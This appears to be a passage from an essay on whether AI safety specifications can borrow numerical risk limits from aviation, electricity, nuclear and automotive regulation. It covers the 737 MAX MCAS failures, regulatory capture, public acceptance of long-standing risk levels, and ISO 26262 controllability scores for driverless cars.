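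Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", which is milder than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US air accident investigator, this classification depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly in time. Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by making the stabilizer move by itself. It did not simulate a broken sensor, which would also have set off several other warnings. In the accidents, the control column shook and the crews received alerts that their speed and altitude readings disagreed. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed.

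FAA guidance told test pilots to allow about one second to notice a fault and three more to react. The joint review found that manufacturers seemed to treat this as a fact about airline pilots. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so the calculation was:

4 seconds × 0.27 degrees per second ≈ 1.1 degrees

A pilot should be able to overcome that. But the review team could find no study that supported the four-second figure. Three of those seconds come from 1960s guidance, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study found that working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected something to go wrong. Manufacturers had to justify the time they assumed a pilot needed to notice a fault only if it was less than one second.

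In 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing was not required to tell the FAA about this, and the committee found no evidence that any of the four authorized representatives who knew of it told the agency.

### What a formal proof would have shown

Suppose Boeing had used GS AI methods, with a world model that included the FAA's four seconds. In a simple version, the chance that MCAS causes a crash on a given flight is:

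P(crash) = P(false activation) × P(crew fails to recover)

If every crew responds within four seconds, and a plane is always recoverable after four seconds, the second factor is zero. The verifier can then prove that the plane meets any threshold, no matter how often the sensor breaks. That proof would be valid but would not have prevented the crashes.

Suppose, for illustration, that MCAS activates falsely once in 100,000 flights and one crew in ten fails to recover. It would then cause one crash per million flights. For the rate to fall to one in a billion, no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail to recover, and nobody had evidence that pilots were that reliable.

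Formal methods would probably have helped with one of the faults. If a pilot corrected the stabilizer with the switches on the control wheel, MCAS waited five seconds and, if the sensor still gave a high reading, pushed the nose down again. A verifier that explored every sequence of events would have found this loop, which Boeing's engineers could overlook or play down. One authorized representative did raise the issue of repeated activation inside Boeing in 2016, without much effect. The verifier could also have calculated how many seconds of delay in the pilots' response the plane could survive, and the FAA could have compared that number with how quickly real pilots respond.

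Dalrymple and colleagues expect assumptions to be easier to challenge once developers write them down. This is a real benefit, but the four-second figure was already written down in the FAA's guidance. A developer who copied it into a world model could truthfully say that it came from the regulator, and a reader who trusted the regulator would have little reason to look further.

### Was the FAA captured?

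The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blames the Boeing 737 MAX crashes partly on "regulatory capture" of the FAA. Under the Carpenter and Moss test, whether the FAA was captured depends on which part of its work is being judged.

The public interest is fairly easy to state here. Passengers needed a plane that one broken sensor could not bring down, and pilots who knew that MCAS existed. Boeing's later redesign makes it hard to object that a second sensor input would have made the plane more dangerous or far too expensive.

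The four-second guidance is a poor example of regulatory capture. It went out of date as cockpits changed, and the joint review's findings suggest neglect more than pressure from manufacturers. Even honest officials can leave an outdated number in place for decades. A developer who adopted the figure would inherit an old mistake, which is just as dangerous as capture but needs a different remedy.

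The way the FAA applied its rules looks worse. It accepted Boeing's argument that fitting the MAX with a modern crew-alerting system would be impractical and too expensive, although such systems had been common on new designs since 1982. FAA managers also sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, for instance over lightning protection on Boeing's 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43% of those who replied thought that the agency delegated too much to industry. Many believed that its senior leaders cared too much about companies' business goals, which is roughly what staff at a culturally captured agency would report.

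The 2013 minutes are unusually good evidence of intent, because Boeing's employees wrote down both what they wanted to avoid and how they would avoid it. How much of the FAA's failure they caused is less clear. According to the joint review, the agency received information about MCAS in fragments, spread over groups that did not talk to each other enough. A better-staffed FAA might have connected those fragments despite Boeing's efforts. Still, the case for capture in the FAA's oversight of Boeing is thin only on causation, and reasonably strong otherwise.

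It was probably weak capture, because passengers would not be safer without certification. The joint review's chairman noted that airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and certification deserves some of the credit for that record.

Boeing classed MCAS faults as less than catastrophic, so it did not need a looser limit on catastrophic faults. A developer who takes only the numerical limits from aviation therefore inherits little of Boeing's influence, but one who also takes the accepted assumptions and usual ways of classifying faults inherits the parts that failed.

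### What has changed since

The FAA let the plane fly again in November 2020, with new software that compares both sensors. The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes the independent team that the agency had set up to evaluate the redesign.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about their designs and requires the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf. In 2024 the FAA updated its main rule on assessing system failures, drawing on proposals an advisory group had made more than twenty years earlier.

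Congress and the FAA have already loosened some of the reforms. The 2020 Act set a two-year deadline after which the FAA could not certify a new airliner without a modern crew-alerting system. Boeing missed the deadline with two further versions of the MAX, and Congress exempted them in December 2022 in return for other safety improvements. In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for individual planes, a task the agency had taken away after the crashes. These decisions may be sensible, but a developer who borrows aviation rules should check which version she is using and who asked for the latest change.

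### Would new standards be any safer?

If regulators wrote new standards for AI to avoid any industry influence on the old ones, AI companies would certainly take part. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how the industry gains influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems policymakers work on, thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of information. These are experts' impressions and don't show that any particular rule changed, so they fall well short of the Carpenter and Moss test. But they suggest that the channels that mattered at Boeing are open to AI companies too.

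Political spending on AI regulation has grown since then. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political fund called Leading the Future, which started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger safeguards. AI companies do not all want the same rules, so rivals may expose each other's lobbying. However, the people a grid controller would affect have no comparable fund.

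Companies may also lobby for rules that are too demanding. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) discusses the economist Sam Peltzman's view that even useful safety rules can protect big firms from competition. Large drug companies can more easily afford the trials required by the US drug regulator than small ones can, and many small American banks closed because of the cost of complying with the financial rules passed in 2010. A specification that required a very expensive world model could likewise benefit the largest AI companies, whether or not the expense made anyone safer.

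Old standards look less open to capture than new ones, because no AI company was there to argue for a looser limit when HSE published its limits on tolerable risk in 1988. But electricity companies, chemical firms and aircraft makers already had interests at stake, and some of them will now build the AI systems. If an aircraft manufacturer develops an AI autopilot, it will inherit aviation standards that it has lobbied over for decades.

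### Choosing the convenient standard

A company that had no influence over existing standards can still choose which one to borrow. Carpenter and Moss describe banks that picked their markets or legal form to come under the least rigorous regulator. The company behind the grid controller could similarly choose the looser of HSE's two societal risk curves, which allows accidents that kill 50 or more people to happen ten times as often as the other does.

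Choosing the loosest standard is a problem even if none of the standards was captured. Suppose four regulators each tried honestly to find the right limit, and each was as likely to end up too lax as too strict. A standard picked at random would be too lax half the time. The loosest of the four would be too lax unless all four were too strict, which happens one time in sixteen. A developer who always picks the loosest therefore gets a limit that is too lax about 94% of the time, and can still truthfully say that an independent regulator set it.

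Developers can also mix parts of different standards. The certification rules for the 737 MAX combined requirements from 1967, from the date of Boeing's application and from years in between. This is legal for an updated design, and new requirements would often make little sense for old parts. Boeing also drew on several FAA guidance documents to show that its systems were safe, but followed none in full.

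One of these combinations made a large difference to the arithmetic. In some less common flight conditions, Boeing treated an MCAS failure as "hazardous", so its probability had to stay below one in ten million, or 10⁻⁷. Boeing multiplied the chance of the failure by the chance that the plane would be in those conditions, which it took to be one in a thousand:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

The system itself could then fail a thousand times more often than the limit seemed to allow. The one-in-a-thousand figure came from an FAA guide to test flights. The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered that the figure was meant there to help choose which conditions to test, and that using it in this calculation was not standard practice. Both numbers came from respectable sources, but nobody had approved using them together.

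Borrowing an existing standard is safer than writing a new specification only if the developer doesn't control what she borrows. A regulator could name the standard before she builds the system, and require her to take its definitions, measurement methods and limits together. If no regulator will do this, she could at least be required to list every standard that plausibly applies and explain why she rejected the stricter ones. US aviation law has a version of this rule, since an updated plane must meet the latest requirements unless the manufacturer can justify an exception. But the joint review found that the manufacturer and the FAA still negotiated compliance, and Boeing got its exception for crew alerts.

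Some new standards are unavoidable, because no aviation or electricity rule describes how often a given AI system misreads a sensor. The system's developer will usually know more about that than anyone else, so AI companies will have an information advantage whether standards are borrowed or new, and borrowing mainly protects the threshold from their influence.

### How to find out

Investigators can apply the Carpenter and Moss test to a single standard if they can see the regulator's earlier drafts, the companies' requests and the reasons for each change. A record of refusals would count strongly against capture, as Ofgem's first decision on the frequency plan does. Without such records, researchers can mostly only compare what companies wanted with what they got, and Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, warns that such studies have struggled to demonstrate capture. The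 House committee received an estimated 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA and others, but asked for them only after two planes had crashed.

Selective borrowing would be easier to study. Once developers have published enough GS AI specifications, researchers could list the standards each developer might reasonably have used and record which one the developer chose. With four candidates, a developer who ignored strictness would pick the loosest about a quarter of the time. If developers picked the loosest standard in most cases, even standards that no company had ever influenced would protect the public less than their authors intended.

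## Whether a long-standing risk level shows public acceptance

A limit can be free of industry influence and still lack public support. The strong view depends on people accepting the risk that a standard allows, and its defenders can point out that many standards are old. Aviation, for example, has used the same failure probability since the 1970s, and people keep flying. But silence about a number is weak evidence of consent if hardly anyone knows it exists. It helps to look at how regulators arrived at three of the numbers that a GS AI developer might want to inherit.

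### One in a billion

Under US guidance, a system failure that would kill several people, usually by destroying the plane, should have an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces this figure to Concorde, the supersonic airliner. In the 1960s its British regulators reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Severe accidents happen about once in a million flight hours.
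2. Faults in aircraft systems cause about a tenth of them.
3. A plane has no more than 100 different system failures that could be catastrophic, and each can have an equal share of the total.

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

The first step comes from history, the second is a rough estimate, and the regulators assumed the third because adding up every hazard was impractical. They never asked how much passengers would pay for a safer plane. If a modern airliner had 1,000 failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, the total risk would be ten times what the regulators intended.

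The International Federation of Airworthiness gives a different rationale for the rate of one fatal accident per million hours, which is that a 100-year life lasts roughly as long, about 876,000 hours. The FAA's history of the number doesn't include this comparison. People can find new reasons for a number long after it was adopted, which makes the original choice look better supported than it was.

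The FAA kept its one-in-a-billion figure when it revised its safety assessment rules in August 2024. *System Safety Assessments* (2024) updates criteria that date from 1970, mainly to deal with hidden faults that go unnoticed until a second fault occurs. The FAA says experience in service has shown the resulting level of safety to be acceptable. But it credits this to the numbers together with fail-safe design, under which no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and it warns that meeting the number alone is not enough.

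Some comments on the new rule did raise value questions. Canada's regulator wanted any failure that could kill someone to count as catastrophic. The FAA decided that a failure that might kill a "relatively small number" of people could still count as hazardous, a class of failures allowed to happen a hundred times as often as catastrophic ones. A note in its proposal had defined a small number as one, but the FAA dropped the note after Boeing, Airbus and others called it too restrictive. The FAA refused an industry request to count only people on board, so ground crew deaths still count.

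The FAA names only manufacturers, their trade associations and foreign regulators as commenters on these definitions. Passengers were free to comment, but few could have known that the meaning of "small number" was in dispute.

### Three hours a year

Britain has a standard for how much generating capacity to keep available, separate from the limit on frequency drops. It allows supply to fall short of demand for no more than three hours in an average year. Most of those hours would pass without blackouts, because the system operator can first take other measures, such as lowering the voltage.

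UK government's *Reliability Standard Methodology* (2013) derives this figure from two prices. An extra kilowatt of capacity, from a gas plant that runs only at peak times, costs £47.18 a year. In each hour of shortage, it supplies one kilowatt-hour that customers would otherwise lose, and they value that at £16.95 according to a survey. The extra kilowatt is therefore worth buying if shortages would otherwise exceed:

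£47.18 / £16.95 ≈ 2.78 hours a year

This is an explicit valuation. The government commissioned a survey of households and small businesses instead of assuming that the public was happy with the past level of shortages. It also published the formula and its inputs, so anyone can see what would change the answer.

The standard depends a good deal on who is asked. Households valued a lost kilowatt-hour at £10.29 and small businesses at £35.49, and £16.95 is an average weighted by how much electricity each group uses. Using only the household value would have produced a standard of about 4.6 hours, and using only the small-business value would have produced one of 1.3 hours. The government left out large industrial users because it assumed they could adjust their demand. Combined with high and low estimates of the cost of a new plant, these values give standards from 0.9 to 6.4 hours. Averaging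 also obscures how much more an outage matters to the ventilator patient than to neighbours who would only miss a television programme.

The survey also measured the value of supply both by how much people would pay to avoid a power cut and by how much compensation they would accept for one. The compensation figure was larger. The UK government attributes the gap to people's sense that they already own a reliable supply, and it used the larger figure because it thought the smaller one would undervalue reliability. That choice is reasonable if customers have a right to the reliability they are used to, but if they don't, the standard should be looser. So even this openly calculated number gives some extra weight to the level of reliability people already had.

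### A tenth of one percent

American nuclear regulators took a long time to set a numerical safety goal. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how they used to judge that a plant posed "no undue risk" without calculating how much risk remained. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission urged the NRC to explain its safety objectives more clearly. In 1980, the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed trial limits.

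The committee compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. Pollution from a coal plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours. For the same output from a nuclear plant, the committee proposed a limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two. It also suggested that operators should spend up to $1 million to prevent a delayed cancer death and up to $5 million to prevent an early death.

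The policy that the NRC adopted in 1986 uses a simpler comparison. For someone living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The NRC applies the same fraction to cancer, compared with the risk from all other causes of cancer. Americans had roughly a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first goal comes to:

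0.001 × 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year

The NRC's safety goal for reactors sets the added risk at 0.1% of the background risk, or one in two million. The background risk comes from historical data, but those data can't show that 0.1% is the right fraction. The NRC chose it because it considered such an addition insignificant. HSE, by contrast, based its limit for workers on the risk that large groups of workers already ran. Under the NRC's approach, if roads and workplaces became twice as safe, reactors would also have to become twice as safe to meet the goal, even if nobody's view of nuclear power had changed.

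In a comment on the draft policy that the NRC (2024) later released, one respondent rejected any attempt by the agency to define acceptable risk. The agency's safety goals are not a regulation, and they do not cover workers or the environment. Yet in 1990 the Commission told its staff to use them to define "how safe is safe enough" (NRC, 1998).

*Affirmative safety* (2024), which proposes requiring AI developers to prove that their risks are below limits set by regulators, cites the 0.1% figure as an example of nuclear regulation. The main text presents it as something that plants "must" achieve, and only a footnote explains that the 0.1% is a fraction of other risks. A reader could easily conclude that the United States has a binding rule allowing a one in a thousand chance of death.

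### What people's choices reveal

The best-known argument for trusting long-standing risk levels comes from the American engineer Chauncey Starr. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he suggested that society had worked out acceptable balances of risk and benefit by trial and error, so researchers could find those balances in accident statistics without asking people what risks they would accept. Economists call preferences inferred from behavior "revealed preferences".

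Starr estimated the deaths per hour of exposure for various activities and compared them with the benefits. He concluded that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them, such as electric power. He also found that the accepted risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. If he is right, long use of a standard is good evidence that the public accepts it. But Starr acknowledged that his method could not distinguish what was best for society from what was merely traditional.

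Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues emphasized that weakness much more in *Acceptable Risk* (1981). People may have lived with a past risk because they didn't know about it, had no alternative, or lacked the power to bargain for something better. A worker who inhaled asbestos in 1950 did not accept the risk of cancer if nobody had told her about it. A colleague who knew but could find no other job accepted it only in a very weak sense.

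They also argued that people accept options rather than risks. Someone who buys a plane ticket prefers the trip, with its price and its danger, to staying at home. She hasn't compared it with a slightly more expensive trip on a safer plane, because no airline sells tickets by failure probability. Her purchase therefore doesn't show that she thinks 10⁻⁹ is the right failure probability.

An earlier survey gives this criticism some support. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people in Oregon about 30 activities and technologies, and the respondents considered the existing risks of most of them too high. This shows that people can live with a risk for years and still object to it when asked. The sample was small and came from members of a civic organisation and their spouses, so it is weak evidence about the public at large.

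The criticism applies less to aviation than to the other two cases. Passengers hear about crashes, can often travel another way, and have chosen to fly in ever larger numbers. They would also notice a large change in safety. If airliners fly 10 million hours a year and system faults cause catastrophes at the Concorde regulators' total of 10⁻⁷ per hour, there is one such crash a year. At ten times that rate there would be ten, and newspapers would report all of them. So people's willingness to fly is decent evidence that they accept the overall safety record, but not that they would refuse to pay for a better one.

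A household can't choose its own share of the grid's reliability, so its behaviour reveals very little about what level it accepts. Neighbours of a nuclear plant can move, but they have almost no evidence of how dangerous it is. If each neighbour's risk of being killed by the plant were one in two million a year, 10,000 of them would suffer an average of one death in 200 years. If the plant were ten times as dangerous, the average would be one in 20 years, but most of those deaths would come together in a single rare accident. The neighbours could see decades without an accident in either case, so they couldn't tell which risk they faced.

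British customers have also probably never lived with the three hours of expected shortfall that the standard allows. DESNZ's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026) comes from the independent panel that checks the system operator's calculations for the energy department. The panel notes that since 2014, the "revealed preferences" of the operator and ministers have been for more security than the standard requires. People who are content with today's supply are therefore content with a lower risk than the standard allows.

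The preferences the panel describes aren't the customers' own, either. NESO would lose some of its reputation in a blackout but pays none of the cost of buying too much capacity, so it has a reason to be cautious with other people's money. The panel has no evidence that NESO has substantially exploited this position. Still, a researcher who applied Starr's method to the amount of capacity Britain buys would learn more about officials' preferences than about those of bill-payers.

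### Different agencies, different prices for a life

If existing safety rules revealed what the public was willing to pay for safety, different regulators should reveal roughly the same thing. Tengs, Adams and colleagues (1995), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*, gathered estimates for 587 American measures, from vaccinations to pollution controls. For each one, they divided the net cost by the number of years of life it would save. The overall median was $42,000 per year of life, in 1993 dollars. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion for each year. The medians for five regulators were:

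| US regulator | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | $23,000 |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | $68,000 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | $78,000 |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration | $88,000 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | $7,600,000 |

The last figure is about 330 times the first. In a follow-up study of 185 measures, Tengs and Graham (1996) estimated that the country could save about 60,000 more lives a year for the same money by spending it on the most cost-effective measures.

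A developer who inherits limits from several of these fields may therefore have an inconsistent specification. Suppose her grid controller can reduce either the risk of electrocution or the pollution from backup generators. If she takes one limit from a workplace regulator and the other from an environmental one, the controller might spend millions to save a year of life by cutting pollution, but not spend a hundred thousand to save one by preventing electrocution. Both limits might be lawful, but it's hard to believe that the public wants to spend such different amounts to save a year of life.

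The comparison is less damning than it looks. A median shows what a typical measure cost, not the most that an agency would have been willing to pay. Aviation officials may have had many cheap improvements to choose from. To find out how much an agency values a year of life, a researcher would need to compare the most expensive measures it adopted with the cheapest ones it rejected. The data also included measures that nobody had put into effect, as the law professor Lisa Heinzerling later argued against people who used such lists to attack regulation. People may also have good reasons to pay more to prevent some deaths than others, for instance when a factory imposes the risk on neighbours who get nothing in return.

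Even so, a 330-fold gap is too large to attribute to such reasons without evidence. At least some of these rules probably allow risks that the public would pay to reduce, or prevent risks that it would rather tolerate.

### Testing for status quo bias

People may also favour an existing risk level just because it exists, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. For example, Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, surveyed customers of a Californian power company, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each group could choose among several combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the customers with reliable service preferred what they had, and only 6% wanted the other group's poorer service with a 30% discount. Among the customers with unreliable service, 58% preferred what they had, and only 6% would pay 30% more for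 the better service.

Some of them may have chosen to live where the service suited them, or bought a generator. But this is unlikely to explain such a neat reversal. If a regulator had asked each group whether it accepted its current level of reliability, most people in both would have said yes, and the regulator would have reached opposite conclusions in the two places.

Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Someone who objects to both raising and lowering a quantity should explain why its present value is the best one. If she can't, her preference is probably due to status quo bias.

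The three-hour standard passed this test in 2013. If it had been cut to two hours, the last kilowatts bought to meet it would each have cost £47.18 a year and prevented only about £34 of losses. Raising it to six hours would have left customers without kilowatts that each cost £47.18 a year and were worth up to £102. The government could therefore explain why either change would make people worse off, at least on its own valuation.

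That explanation is harder to give now because the survey and the cost estimates are more than ten years old. If the value people place on supply or the cost of capacity has changed much since then, the formula no longer gives three hours. If people now valued a lost kilowatt-hour at £30 and capacity cost the same, it would give about 1.6 hours. If the cost of capacity had instead risen to £70 a kilowatt and the value of supply had not changed, it would give about 4.1 hours. Someone who would defend three hours in both cases can't be relying on the formula.

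The expert panel has asked for a review of the standard and both of its inputs. The UK government's *Exploring reliability standard metrics in net zero transition* also warns that the present standard may not capture the risks of a grid that depends on the weather. In a 2015 report to the government, the panel had said that a single value for lost supply is too simple, because it matters how long a cut lasts and whether people are warned. Ministers nevertheless kept the three-hour standard for the auctions whose terms they confirmed in July 2026, according to *Capacity Market reset*, a briefing by the law firm CMS.

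NESO's recommendation for one of those auctions looks even more like status quo bias. Its new modelling methods alone would have produced a lower target than before, so NESO added a "risk premium" of 0.4 gigawatts to keep reliability in line with earlier decisions. The panel supported the premium for consistency, but according to DESNZ's report, it also raises the question of whether the recent level is still appropriate. Under the reversal test, somebody has to answer that question, and the panel has no authority to do so.

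### In defence of old numbers

There are good reasons to keep a standard that nobody would choose today. Companies that build power stations and aircraft to last for decades need some confidence that the rules won't change soon after they have paid for the work. Customers also plan around the standard. A hospital deciding how large a backup generator to buy needs to know roughly how often the grid will fail.

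An old standard also has a track record. The one-in-a-billion figure began as a rough calculation, but decades of flying have since tested the planes built under it. A new number would lack this evidence, even if it were better argued. This defence is strongest for a developer who adopts the whole set of practices, because the experience the FAA relies on comes from planes with fail-safe designs. A developer who copies the number but ignores the ban on catastrophic single failures can't cite the record as support.

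The burden of changing a rule can also outweigh the benefit. In the 2024 rulemaking, the FAA first proposed its own requirements for how aircraft structures must withstand system failures, which it considered simpler than the European ones and in some cases more cautious. Manufacturers and foreign regulators objected that two sets of rules would mean extra work for everyone. The FAA gave way and largely copied the European text, partly because the similar requirements it had been using for years had proved satisfactory.

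Bostrom and Ord accept reasons of this kind, so someone who prefers the present value because a change would be costly or dangerous passes their test. But these reasons support leaving an existing system alone more than they support extending its limit to a new one. The operator of an unbuilt grid controller has no old equipment to replace, and the developer can verify the controller against a stricter limit by changing one line of the specification. Meeting that limit may mean paying for more batteries, which is a cost of added safety rather than of departing from established practice.

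A new system can also make a lower risk level cheaper to achieve. If an AI controller halved the grid's cost of providing the same backup, the formula behind the three-hour standard would give about 1.4 hours. People who had accepted three hours when capacity was expensive would have no reason to keep accepting that level.

### America reopens its radiation rules

For about fifty years, American nuclear plants, hospitals and laboratories have had to keep radiation doses within maximum limits and, below those limits, "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, traces the ALARA duty to the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose, however small, adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size.

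In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA, and to consider fixed limits instead. The NRC published its proposal in July 2026. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the agency kept the linear model because it found no good scientific evidence for a dose below which radiation is categorically safe. But it proposed abolishing ALARA. According to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026), the NRC says operators couldn't tell how much reduction was enough, enforcement had become subjective, and companies had spent money without making anyone meaningfully safer.

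In place of ALARA, operators would have to take stricter precautions as workers' expected doses approached the limit. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the agency was not lowering its safety standards. But Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, says in The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026) that workers and the public would face higher doses "just to save the nuclear industry money". According to WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026), the NRC and the industry's trade association expect doses to stay far below the limits anyway. Companies have a reason to keep doses down, since work in areas of higher radiation is slower and more expensive.

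For fifty years, the public has accepted the doses that operators achieved under a duty to keep reducing them, and those doses were much lower than the main limits. If doses rise after the duty ends, that history will be weak evidence that the public accepts the new level. A developer who had copied only the main dose limits into a specification might think that nothing had changed, because those limits would stay the same.

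The proposal also doesn't show that Americans now accept more radiation. The president wants to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050, and the industry had complained about ALARA for years. His election gives the change some authority, but few people voted for him because of their views on radiation doses. Fischhoff and his co-authors warned that an old risk level might reflect bargaining power more than consent, and a new one might too.

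The NRC has reopened other rules too. In June 2026 it proposed changes to the security standards for nuclear plants, and it proposed sweeping changes to reactor licensing on the same day it announced the radiation proposal. Comments on the radiation rule closed on 31 August. A few days earlier, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) described the change as still to come, and the agency expected to finish the rule within months. The Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA in its own work.

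If a standard that regulators around the world had adopted can lose half its content within about two years, no standard is settled for good. People can still have good reason to treat a standard as binding while it lasts, as they do with taxes, even if a later government may reverse it. But the premise is about what the public accepts now, and a standard's age is a poor substitute for finding that out directly.

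### How to measure acceptance

The simplest evidence would come from surveys that control for status quo bias. For the three-hour standard, researchers could offer a representative sample of customers several levels of reliability, each with its effect on bills, and tell only a random half which level is the current one. If both halves mostly chose something close to three hours, the premise would be well supported. If only the half that knew the current level chose it, they would be choosing it because it was labeled as current.

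A survey works less well for very small probabilities, because few people can judge the difference between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. Researchers could instead describe the expected number of crashes per decade and the change in ticket prices. For nuclear risks, it might be better to convene people who live near plants, give them several days with experts who disagree, and let them recommend a limit. They would need to know what safer alternatives cost so that they could weigh the risk against those options.

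The answers could count against the middle view as well as the strong one. If people want a stricter limit than the old standard, the standard can still serve as a minimum. But the value that households in the 2013 survey put on their supply implied 4.6 hours of shortfall, not three. If most customers would accept more shortages in return for lower bills, even the minimum is stricter than they want, and someone would have to explain why they should pay for it on behalf of small businesses and the ventilator patient.

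## Whether standards built around human operators fit AI systems

The strong view also holds only if the standard fits an AI system as well as it fits the people and machines it was written for. Surveys might show that people accept three hours of electricity shortfall a year, but they would be accepting it from a grid that engineers run. Sometimes the human operator is only a background assumption, as in FAA guidance that gave pilots four seconds to deal with a fault. The main safety standard for car electronics is easier to examine because it includes a score for what the driver can do.

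### The driver's score

Carmakers use ISO 26262 to decide how rigorously they must engineer the electronics behind systems such as airbags, steering and brakes. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, explains how the ratings work. Engineers give each hazard three scores:

- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries);
- exposure, from E0 (the car is almost never in a situation where the fault is dangerous) to E4 (very frequently);
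- controllability, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control), for an average driver with normal training.

If any score is zero, ordinary quality control is enough. Otherwise the engineers add the scores. A total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C, and 10 gives D, which has the strictest requirements.

Suppose a fault makes a car pull to one side in traffic. It could kill someone (S3) and cars are in traffic very often (E4), but most drivers can easily steer against it (C1):

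3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so level B

In a car with no driver, nobody can steer against it, so controllability becomes C3:

3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so level D

The fault is no more likely than before, but the target for random hardware failures tightens from 100 to 10 per billion hours. If the manufacturer relies on a part's record in earlier cars instead, the limit tightens from 100 to 1. So a developer who copied the level B figure from an ordinary car into a driverless car's specification would be using a limit that is adequate only when a person is driving.

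ISO 26262 can still apply to a car without a driver, since engineers can score every hazard as C3, the rating for hazards that are difficult or impossible to control. This score leads to strict requirements even for parts that contribute nothing to the automation. *Controllability and Driving Automation* (2025), an SAE paper, describes these requirements as a key challenge for the parts' suppliers. The paper points out that such a part works and fails in the same ways whether or not the car has a driver. But the effects of a failure can be much worse when there is no driver to compensate for it.

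A stricter level doesn't fix everything. Schildbach notes that ISO 26262 rests on a tacit assumption that a car becomes safe when a faulty function switches itself off. That is reasonable for stability control, because the driver keeps driving, but a driverless car has to keep working until it can stop somewhere safe. The standard also covers only malfunctions. If a car's software works as its designers intended and still mistakes a cyclist for a shadow, ISO 26262 does not cover the failure, and carmakers have to turn to a companion standard, ISO 21448.

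Schildbach warns that the failure rates in ISO 26262 are generally too high for people to accept in automated vehicles. Engineers use them as development targets, and the finished systems fail far less often. A verifier that treated 10 failures per billion hours as acceptable would therefore allow more risk than the industry's systems pose in practice. The standard defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", so the developer still has to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

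Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid examined three driver-assistance systems and argue that automation undermines human control as a main way of reducing hazards, even when a driver is still in the car. To fill this gap in fully driverless vehicles, *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how reliably the car can bring itself to a safe stop before a fault becomes dangerous, and how well pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers can anticipate what it will do. Three of its six authors work for Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck.

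The proposal separates what a fallback should do from what it can do on a given road. A car may have a function for pulling onto the hard shoulder, but that function is useless where a broken-down lorry blocks the way. A manufacturer would have to report the conditions it tested, the number of tests and a cautious estimate of the success rate. This is a sensible repair, but the acceptable success rate would depend partly on "stakeholder risk tolerance". The manufacturer would also be scoring the abilities of its own product, whereas under the current standard it scores those of the driver.

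Carmakers will have to wait for an official answer. *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), a presentation by the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, gives late 2027 as the expected date for a third edition of ISO 26262. ISO lists the new edition's part on software as a draft that member bodies can still comment on.

### Careful and competent drivers

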